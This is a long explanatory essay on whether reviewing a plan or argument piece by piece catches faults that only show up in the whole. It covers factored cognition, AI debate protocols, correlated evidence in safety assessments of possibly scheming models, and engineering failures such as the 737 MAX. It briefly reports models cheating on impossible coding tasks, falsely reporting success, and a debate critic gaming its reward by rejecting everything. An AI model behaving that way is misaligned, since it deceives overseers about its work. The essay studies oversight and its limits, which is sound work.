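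Ought (2020) then tested something closer to component review. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations to rebut them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the claim passed only if every step did.

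| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Subclaims as well, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The last row shows few false approvals, but the judges also rejected most of the true claims, and Ought chose the passing score for each row after seeing the data. Under a different, equally reasonable rule, the step-by-step judges accepted nine of the 25 false claims. The results also don't show that the extra layer of subclaims helped.

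In one of those nine errors, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quoted words "kids" and "brats" seemed to fit. Details scattered through the review showed that the characters were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation could establish this. In another, four subclaims seemed to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread, when the reviewer was actually glad that its artistic treatment of history had spread. The rebutting expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation showed it.

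These were small trials with people. According to a comment on *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Ought chose tasks where success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would refute factored cognition. A current language model can also read a whole film review in seconds, which makes scattered details much easier to find. But the user then has to trust the model's judgement of the whole, which decomposition was meant to avoid.

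### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute challenged amplification in March 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky began with a point he expected Christiano to accept: "Not every system of locally aligned parts has globally aligned output". He argued that the system must have some further property for its output to be aligned, and he couldn't see what Christiano thought that property was.

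Yudkowsky adapts the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who speaks only English but follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. To people outside, the answers look like those of a Chinese speaker. Yudkowsky adds that the person inside couldn't order the food they wanted, because they don't know which symbols are about food. He thinks a large team of short-lived agents would be in the same position, and calls it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Each member works for a day, passes on messages and never sees the overall picture, so its good intentions can guide only what it understands.

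His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires understanding calculus. He imagined agents that start with arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their single day. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent the method except by blindly operating a larger program that understood it. Even if they could refuse to perform a step, they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

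Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as training a system to win approval by any available means. He plans to build weak agents without such pressures, combine them without introducing new ones, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out an unaligned process together, and attributed the dispute to "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work". He wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where the two expected different results.

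The two men therefore agree that alignment doesn't automatically pass from parts to wholes, but disagree about whether careful design can make it do so. Christiano's answer, even if correct, doesn't cover ordinary interaction faults. A colder night and a shorter window were enough to make the depot fail, without any optimisation pressure. Christiano treats competence as a separate problem, and says imperfect copies of human experts will "mess up all over the place". His argument is meant to show that such mistakes won't turn the system against its users, so it doesn't show that a plan will work.

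### Wentworth's argument and Vendrov's factories

The researcher John Wentworth extended the objection to other properties. He understands how transistors work, how they form a processor, how to write code for that processor and how to train a neural network with the code, but he still doesn't understand what goes on inside a trained network. He concludes that a system built from interpretable parts isn't necessarily interpretable. Similarly, a system built from mere tools isn't necessarily a mere tool. A transistor has no goals, but if AI systems with goals are possible at all, people can build them from transistors.

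Wentworth is more careful about alignment and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Agents with these properties can make a safe whole if they are capable enough to understand the entire system and coordinate, because each can work out which of its actions will make the whole behave well. This argument fails for limited agents that see only their own part. As people divide a system into smaller pieces, its behavior depends more on how the pieces combine. For example, an overseer could check every logic gate in a running computer and find nothing suspicious while the program did something malicious.

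Ivan Vendrov replied that supporters of factored cognition already accept that composing understandable pieces doesn't guarantee an understandable system. He argued that engineers can still choose to build one, and cited chip factories with billions of components, the Linux kernel with its tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations involving millions of people. Vendrov considers the remaining work more a matter of engineering than research. He worries that equally powerful systems that nobody understands may be much easier to build.

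His examples show that people can manage very large systems made of parts, which Wentworth hadn't denied, but they offer less support for component review. Kernel developers check Linux as a whole rather than relying only on the approval of each file. They compile it, run it and fix the faults that users report. Similarly, chip makers test finished chips and armies hold exercises. The designers of these systems also chose where to divide them and could revise the boundaries over many years, whereas a reviewer usually receives an AI-generated plan already divided.

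Vendrov's worry applies to plans too. A depot with a 7 MW connection would be easy to review in parts because it has spare capacity, but a planner told to minimise costs will choose 5 MW, which leaves none.

The two 2018 proposals also cite human organisations as evidence that divided work can succeed. Christiano and colleagues add that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people because the copies have no politics or conflicting preferences. Wentworth disputes this in a later, deliberately one-sided essay and in the discussion that followed. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and rarely competed for credit but still had many coordination problems. An engineer in the discussion recalled projects in which the best fix for a laser problem might be a different algorithm, so somebody had to know about both. Others answered that conflicting interests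 cause much of the inefficiency in real firms, so experience with firms may not apply to identical copies. Wentworth's argument seems stronger for interaction faults, because the depot's reviewers all wanted the buses to run but each lacked a number that another reviewer had.

### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends the dispute from parts of a system to pieces of evidence. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of its four authors, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent AI debate. It examines a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. The agents and their human colleagues would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If that probability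 is high enough, developers deploy the model and it joins the research on its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the first agents are honest. Much of the research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a test of honesty shows about a more advanced model. An output-level failure is an unnoticed error in an individual piece of research. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece is correct within its stated uncertainty, but people combine the pieces wrongly.

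They illustrate the second kind with ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Together the papers look very convincing if they are independent. But they may all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten can mislead at once.

An example with invented numbers shows the scale of the problem. Before any research, the model is as likely to be scheming as not. A safe model gives a reassuring result in 90 per cent of studies. A scheming model does so in 30 per cent of studies if the shared theory is true and in 90 per cent if it is false. There is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is false, so each paper can correctly report that a scheming model would give a reassuring result 36 per cent of the time. One reassuring result multiplies the odds of safety by 2.5. If an assessor treats ten such results as independent, the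 odds become 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500 to 1. The correct odds are only about 10 to 1, because a false theory would make all ten studies useless. More papers based on the same theory can't improve on 10 to 1, which still leaves a 9 per cent chance of scheming.

Checking papers in pairs may not reveal the problem. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. For example, toss two coins, and let paper A be wrong if the first lands heads, paper B if the second lands heads, and paper C if the coins match. Each paper is wrong half the time, and learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that either of the others is. But all three are wrong whenever both coins land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if the papers were independent. As with the depot, somebody has to consider all three together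 to see the problem.

These correlations can arise because copies of a model share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods. They can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. Relying on a few key papers makes the correlations simpler, but then people have to trust whoever selected the papers.

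Human research has many of the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They can produce more work than reviewers have time to read, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

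There is already evidence for some of this. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from earlier in 2026, in which models were given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. They add that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The worry is about harder tasks, where the work is also more difficult to check.

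They argue that existing methods of decomposed oversight don't solve the aggregation problem. In debate, the answers to subquestions fit together as steps in a deductive argument, but in a safety assessment each answer is a probability, and combining them correctly requires knowing how their errors are related. Some subquestions will also remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Decomposition can still help if each subquestion is easier to judge than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

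The paper presents no experiments and doesn't estimate how strongly errors in real AI research are correlated, but it argues its case and proposes tests. Researchers could give non-experts a task that has parts correlated in complicated ways and that experts can mark, then see which oversight method helps most. They could also hide errors in a collection of papers and measure how many the reviewers find. The paper also suggests mapping the correlations with Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain claims affect one another and have already been proposed for engineering safety cases.

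### Correlated evidence and coupled components

The ten papers and the depot fail for different reasons. Learning that one paper is wrong should reduce confidence in the rest, though the papers don't need one another to function. The depot's components affect one another physically, and the plan fails even if every figure in it is known exactly.

Either problem can occur without the other. Two bridges in different cities have no effect on each other, but if both designs rely on the same faulty table of steel strengths, both may collapse. Their reviewers need independent evidence about the steel. The depot's reviewers could have every figure independently measured again and still approve the plan if they never put the figures together.

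The two problems combine when components interact only under certain conditions. Suppose the depot keeps its old timetable, but delays cut the charging window to five hours on one night in ten, and cold weather raises demand to the full 325 kWh per bus on one night in ten. The coupling between charging time and energy demand means the connection overloads when both happen on the same night. If delays and cold are independent, that happens on about four nights a year. If snow causes all the delays, it happens on about 36. In that case, reviewers who know about the coupling but treat the two risks as independent will underestimate the number of overloads by a factor of ten.

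They can also occur together in the review. Suppose a city gives each component of the depot to a separate copy of the same AI model to review. If every copy assumes the usual value for anything outside its own component, they will all miss the overload for the same reason. Anyone who counts their approvals as independent evidence makes the same mistake as the assessor with the ten papers.

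## Can a debate between AIs expose an interaction fault?

In AI debate, one AI system earns reward for defending an answer, another earns reward for showing that it is wrong, and a person judges the result. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. In a recursive debate, the systems break the disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can decide.

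Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) give the example of a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input, and the author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which calls a library of ready-made code. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number and never reads the rest of the pull request. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes describes debate as verifying a whole tree of questions by looking at one path down it.

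If the reviewer is right, this is an interaction fault of order two, because the code suits one version of the library and nothing is wrong with the other version by itself. A critic could expose the bus depot's overload in the same way, by claiming that charging fails on a winter night under the new timetable. The planner might reply that software spreads the load evenly, and the critic would answer that 100 buses need 32.5 MWh while a 5 MW connection delivers only 25 MWh in 5 hours. The critic has to find the fault, which involves three components, but the judge can check it with two multiplications.

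However, the rules must allow the critic to raise an interaction fault. Suppose the planner divides "the plan works" into four claims, one for each component, and all four are true. A critic who can dispute only one of the four has no false claim to choose. Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe this problem in *Debate update*. When they tested debate with people, a dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together. They added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could pursue that question instead.

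The mathematical guarantees for debate apply only if correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct answer to the main claim. The four depot approvals don't meet this condition, so somebody has to reject that division of the plan before the guarantees can apply.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's debaters argued about physics problems before judges who knew little physics. The debates revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument so long that the opponent couldn't find its fatal error.

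As a simple example, let x be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers that might be factors into intervals, and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one does, but neither debater knows which, and finding out would require factoring x. If the opponent picks an interval at random, it will almost certainly pick one without a factor.

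Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the judge could learn to distrust such arguments. Their physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest ones looked much the same. In both cases, one debater says the argument probably has no flaw, the other says it probably has one somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Two honest arguments each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater on it.

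Coupled plans can create the same situation. A simulation may show that a plan fails without showing which components conflict, just as the fast test shows that x has factors without finding them. If the plan has 20 components, the planner can claim that each of the 1,140 groups of three is free of conflict, and only one of those claims has to be false. Engineers often have some idea where to look, but a critic with no such idea is in the same position as the debater facing the intervals.

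### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by no longer requiring anyone to find the flaw. A prover defends an answer, and an estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states the probability that the main claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
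3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the earlier ones.
4. A program draws answers at random with those probabilities and works out what they imply for the main claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's first figure in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim as the new main claim, and the next round begins with higher stakes.
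6. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim, and this decision replaces the random draw.

Suppose the estimator gives the main claim a 30 per cent chance and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's figures for the subclaims imply 90 per cent, the prover gains an average of 0.6 times the stakes for that round, and the estimator loses the same amount. The estimator therefore has to keep its figures consistent from one round to the next, and the judge's decision ties its last figure to the truth.

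Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, as a simple example shows. Suppose a plan depends on 20 conditions, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one condition fails and that each has a 95 per cent chance of holding. If the prover picks a condition and says that its 95 per cent is too low, it gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, for an average of zero.

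An honest prover can be at a disadvantage, though. Suppose all 20 conditions are true, but a dishonest estimator gives the same figures, so that a good plan appears certain to fail. The estimator is wrong by 100 percentage points about the whole plan but by only 5 about each condition. The prover can pursue only one condition, so the stakes in the next round would have to be 20 times as high to compensate.

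### Stability

Stability measures how much an argument can magnify errors of this kind. A decomposition is stable with factor ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that people would accept if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose two-thirds of 99 papers, or 66, support the claim. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong papers is at most 66ε, so the chance that 17 or more are wrong is at most 66ε/17, or about 3.9ε. The multiplier on ε, called ρ, approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

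A conjunction is true only if all its subclaims are true, so a single error overturns it. With q true subclaims, the conclusion is most likely to change if no two errors occur together. It then changes with probability qε, so ρ = q.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if ε is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 66 of 99 papers in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
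| Majority vote, 50 of 99 papers in favour | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| All 4 conditions must hold | 1 | 4 | 4% |
| All 20 conditions must hold | 1 | 20 | 20% |

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their paper's original definition of stability. That definition limited the error in each subclaim's probability given any answers to the earlier subclaims, and it required ρ to be below 1 so that errors would shrink on the way up to the main claim. But this did not account for errors that occur together. An estimator could assign a 1 per cent chance to all 99 papers being wrong at once. Its overall figure for each paper would then be off by only 1 percentage point, although its figure for the second paper would be off by 100 points when the first is wrong. The majority would be overturned 1 per cent of the time, so the error would not shrink. The corrected definition limits each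 subclaim's overall error rate. Under this definition, ρ must be at least 1 for any argument that some set of errors could overturn.

### What the guarantees promise and cost

Completeness means that an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, provided it can answer every subclaim and has a decomposition with a factor of at most ρ at each of d levels. Soundness means that for every prover, some estimator, using only moderately more computation, keeps the prover's average reward below the share of questions the prover answers correctly multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. A prover that always gives false answers therefore earns almost nothing, even if its decomposition is unstable and nobody can find the flaw.

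These guarantees weaken as ρ grows. With three levels, an honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4 but only 1/160,000 if ρ is 20, and training would need a great many debates to detect a difference that small. Soundness also holds only on average over many questions, so a particular false answer may still succeed. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and the proof constructs one using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice.

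Judging the subclaims jointly also takes a lot of computation. The estimator has to assign a probability to each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers to q subclaims. In the proof, its computation grows as q × 2^(3q), multiplied by other factors. That factor is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and about 2 × 10^19 for 20. A prover therefore has to divide a plan into a few pieces at a time, then divide those pieces further.

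Li and colleagues avoid this with a simpler protocol. The prover states an answer for every subclaim, and the critic calculates ρ for the set. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues from there. In the example with 66 supporting papers, a false majority means that at least 17 of them are wrong or don't support the claim, so a random pick finds one of these about a quarter of the time. The critic needs to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Unlike the earlier result, this guarantee covers each question separately.

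The critic catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, or at least 1/ρ^d over a debate with d levels. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch a false answer 95 per cent of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final claims.

This does not help with conjunctions. If 20 conditions must hold at each of three levels, there are 8,000 final claims, and ρ^d is also 8,000. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Debating a plan in which everything must go right takes about as much work as checking everything, unless a critic knows where the fault is and can go straight to it, as in the depot example.

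### Good plans that debate would reject

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their results for yes-or-no questions in a mathematical model. Applied to plans, the results suggest that a debate with a fixed limit on ρ will reject a correct plan if every available way of dividing it is less stable than the limit allows. The protocol remains safe because it still doesn't reward bad plans, but it isn't useful for correct plans of this kind. Many ordinary plans may be of this kind, since a bridge needs all its supports and a product launch may need every permit.

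Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural because an argument that depends on many uncertain human judgements, and fails if any one is wrong, deserves suspicion. That is reasonable for the 50 papers out of 99, but a plan can also be fragile in parts that don't depend on uncertain judgement. If a program calculates the depot's load, the chance of an arithmetic error is close to zero, and multiplying it by 20 does little harm. The lower bound doesn't apply to such calculations either, because people can inspect the formula. It therefore makes sense to first remove from the debate everything that a program can check.

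Spare capacity also improves stability. Suppose the depot's planner claims that no bus needs more than 250 kWh a night and that the charging window is never shorter than 6.5 hours. If the first claim is wrong, the need is 325 kWh per bus, and if the second is wrong, the window is 5 hours. Either error alone overloads a 4 MW connection, so ρ is 2. A 5 MW connection is overloaded only if both errors occur, so ρ is 1. A 7 MW connection can handle both errors together, so ρ is 0. A planner who wants approval can therefore sometimes make the plan sturdier instead of looking for a better argument.

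In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The original problem was to distinguish obfuscated arguments from equally long and fragile honest ones, and the protocol rejects both. Irving agreed. Barnes saw more promise in a protocol that could recognise when debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol could accept some long, fragile arguments, and would suit plans whose engineers can quickly say which part would cause trouble.

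The guarantees also require the two systems to have similar abilities. A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that both should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against. An organisation that checks a powerful planner with a weaker critic would not meet this requirement.

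### Does a joint distribution solve the problem of correlated evidence?

The ten papers Bowkis and colleagues describe, which share one hidden assumption, also raise a problem for debate. The first version of the prover-estimator paper proposed stabilizing fragile arguments by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent.

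*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works out what happens when the evidence is correlated. A student wrote the note and says that no specialist has checked it. As with the ten papers, adding more evidence that relies on the same assumption doesn't help, and checking the pieces one by one doesn't reveal the problem. If the correlation between errors is even 0.01, the average of any number of votes has at least as much variance as the average of 100 independent votes. These calculations are standard, and they support the warning in the original paper.

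The estimator's joint distribution solves part of the problem. Barnes and Christiano had dealt with a small case, in which an honest debater knows that one of two claims is false but not which. Giving each claim a 50 per cent chance of being true would allow both to be true. The debater should instead give the first claim a 50 per cent chance and, if the first is true, give the second a zero chance. Prover-estimator debate extends this to all the subclaims in a round, so the estimator's probabilities can show that three subclaims tend to fail together even when no two of them are correlated.

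The corrected definition also helps, because votes that may all be wrong together no longer count toward stability. If all the votes on a condition can be wrong together, a plan with 20 such conditions still has a ρ of at least 20.

However, the joint distribution covers only the subclaims in one round. If the same faulty forecast affects two branches of a plan and the debate goes down only one, the protocol does not connect them. The ten papers also break the basic condition that correct subclaims must settle the main claim, because all ten can be correct and the conclusion still wrong. A prover could add a subclaim that the papers rely on different assumptions, but then the judge must be able to decide whether they do.

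The judge may share the faulty assumption too. Irving accepted in the same discussion that a systematic human bias can produce unsafe answers even if people check every branch. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists good human input as a requirement, as well as stability.

### Experiments with debate

Experiments so far have mostly used questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and the results are partly encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained models on maths with rewards from an AI judge. When the team trained a single model, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's true accuracy soon peaked, then fell. Accuracy rose along with the scores when the team trained two models to debate.

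*Research update: RL on Debate Games* (2026) describes a similar gain and a new problem. One model proposed solutions to competition maths problems, a critic attacked them, and a weaker model judged. The solutions became more accurate than when the proposer argued alone. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, sometimes after first agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The rules encouraged this by rewarding the critic for every rejection and giving it the last word. The published results come from a single training seed.

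A critic of a coupled plan could use the same tactic by claiming that some components conflict but not saying which. The judge could require the critic to name the components and give figures, but this would also stop an honest critic from objecting if they know from a simulation that a conflict exists but can't locate it.

The judge's ability also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat one-sided advice on code, logic and maths, but only if the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, extra rounds helped when the proposer had learned to exploit the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, whose judgements improved through debate. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set-up,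 debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

Only one of these experiments, Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), tested prover-estimator debate itself. It trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long reading passages. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent in the smallest model. The prover's behaviour hardly changed. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way such models learn, but the models were weak and the debates shallow, so the experiment is weak evidence about current systems. It also didn't test obfuscation. In their sample debate, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next had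 no direct connection to the first, so even a correct verdict would not have settled the original question.

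## What happened when engineers approved the components and not the whole?

Engineers were dividing up the review of complicated machines long before AI systems generated plans. When such a machine fails, investigators can read the test records and question the people who signed them. Their reports on an airliner, a space capsule and a Mars lander show what each group of reviewers checked and what it didn't know.

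### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) to examine its certification of the aircraft's flight controls. JATR's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Much of JATR's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concerns the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when the aircraft meets the air at too steep an angle.

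The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a 1967 design. Under the agency's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must assess the areas it has changed and any areas those changes affect, but not the rest of the aircraft. Boeing presented each change separately. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule was effective for discrete changes but inadequate for assessing the cumulative effect of many changes, how systems work together, and how pilots respond to them.

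Boeing first added MCAS because the MAX might otherwise have failed the handling requirements in tight turns at high speed. A military tanker based on the 767 already had a version, so Boeing's engineers didn't regard it as new. They analysed the effects of failures using Revision C of the software requirements, whose table of settings covered only high speeds. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour close to a stall, and Boeing added low-speed settings in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C, because Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case.

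The tests of the whole aircraft had therefore worked, since they exposed a problem at low speed, but nobody fully reviewed the correction. As with the hospital's corrected forecast, somebody needed to reopen the earlier approvals.

The approval that needed reopening was for a part Boeing hadn't changed since the previous 737, the sensor that measures the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The review did not cover the sensor because it was unchanged and MCAS did not affect it. But MCAS relied on its readings, so a wrong one could now make the aircraft push its own nose down. Preliminary evidence suggested that both crashes involved this interaction. JATR recommended that reviewers examine areas "affecting a change" as well as those affected by it.

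Boeing had an analysis meant to catch combinations of failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which the sensor on one side stopped working and the other gave wrong readings. Boeing already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a wrong reading from a single sensor more dangerous, and the analysis didn't cover that case.

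Pilots were the main safeguard. Boeing assumed that they would respond to a false activation within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer only about 1.1 degrees by then. Boeing also assumed that pilots would return the stabilizer to its proper position after each activation, and concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one. But the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS could also produce other effects in the cockpit, which could distract the crew from the moving stabilizer. Boeing had not fully assessed the pilots' workload when all these effects occurred together.

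The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. JATR found no studies that supported it, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times. A crew that took eight seconds would face about 2.2 degrees of movement. To see the danger, engineers therefore had to consider at least the sensor, the software and the crew together.

Few people were in a position to evaluate MCAS as a whole. Boeing's certification documents were largely revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. Removing MCAS from the draft crew manual also left the FAA board that assessed pilot training with incomplete information about it. JATR concluded that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and recommended a safety assessment that starts from the whole aircraft and includes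 the unchanged parts.

JATR believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabilizer. The paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. JATR's judgements were informed, but its members already knew what had gone wrong.

### Starliner

In December 2019, Boeing launched an uncrewed Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station. The capsule was supposed to copy the mission time from its Atlas V rocket. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time during the last part of the countdown, but a coding error made Starliner copy the time before that part began. After separating from the rocket, the capsule followed the schedule for a different point in the mission, did not perform the correct manoeuvres and never reached the station.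 The rocket's clock was working but had not yet been set when Starliner copied it, so the fault has an interaction order of two.

Boeing had tested the mission in pieces. In *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* (Weitering, 2020), John Mulholland, who ran the programme, explains that a simulation from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and that the engineers thought it "more logical to break the mission phases into chunks" and test each one many times. They also ran tests with the rocket's systems in laboratories in Denver and Houston. Mulholland said they had considered this adequate and were not taking shortcuts, but that in hindsight it was easy to see what they should have done.

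The engineers understandably preferred short simulations, which let them try many more conditions. A hundred variations of a 25-hour simulation would take 104 days on one machine. But when a simulation starts after separation, someone has to enter the mission time. If they enter the correct time, every later manoeuvre will run on schedule and the test will pass. The pair checks on the bus depot failed in much the same way.

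Members of NASA's safety advisory panel were surprised that Boeing had not run a full end-to-end test with the rocket, and said that one might have caught the problems. The timer error didn't depend on unusual weather or a broken part, so one long simulation could have exposed it, provided it began before the final countdown and included a realistic version of the rocket's clock. A joint review by NASA and Boeing listed 61 corrective actions, including better end-to-end testing with simulators that resemble the flight system closely enough to reveal such faults. NASA also planned to recheck the documents that define the interfaces between subsystems.

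Mulholland promised two complete simulations before each future flight, one from launch to docking and one from docking to landing. The simulations are still split at docking, so somebody has to make sure the second starts with the conditions the first produced.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander went silent as planned before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission for NASA, with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) identifies the most probable cause as an early shutdown of the engines that were meant to slow the final descent. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, and the failure would have happened as follows:

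1. The software starts reading the sensors 100 times a second before the lander enters the atmosphere.
2. The legs unfold while the lander is still hanging from its parachute. The jolt produces a false signal that lasts for two readings, and the software records a touchdown.
3. At 40 metres above the ground, the software tests the sensors. The false signal has ended, so they pass.
4. The software starts acting on touchdown records. The old record is still there, so it shuts down the engines.
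5. The lander, already falling at 13 metres a second, hits the ground at about 22 instead of the intended 2.4.

Engineers had tried to prevent this. Under the requirements for the whole lander, the software must not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40. The separate software specification left out that requirement but included another, to start reading the sensors early. This kept the load on the processor steady, because uneven load had been a problem on earlier missions. Both requirements made sense, but with only the second in the specification, the software could record the jolt and keep the record.

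Six checks came close to the fault, as the investigation found:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Leg deployment test, 16 June 1997 | The sensors gave false signals | Nobody recognised their importance |
| Software walkthrough, 30 June 1997 | No error found | The engineer responsible for the sensors was absent |
| Software test with one sensor stuck on | The software ignored the bad sensor, as intended | A brief false signal |
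| Leg deployment on the assembled spacecraft, 4 June 1998 | No touchdown signal | The sensors were wired wrongly |
| Pushing up the footpads after rewiring | The sensors worked | Nobody deployed the legs again |
| Failure analysis by over 50 JPL experts, 1 December 1999 | Early shutdown listed as a possible failure, but no concern raised | The experts relied on Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its tests |

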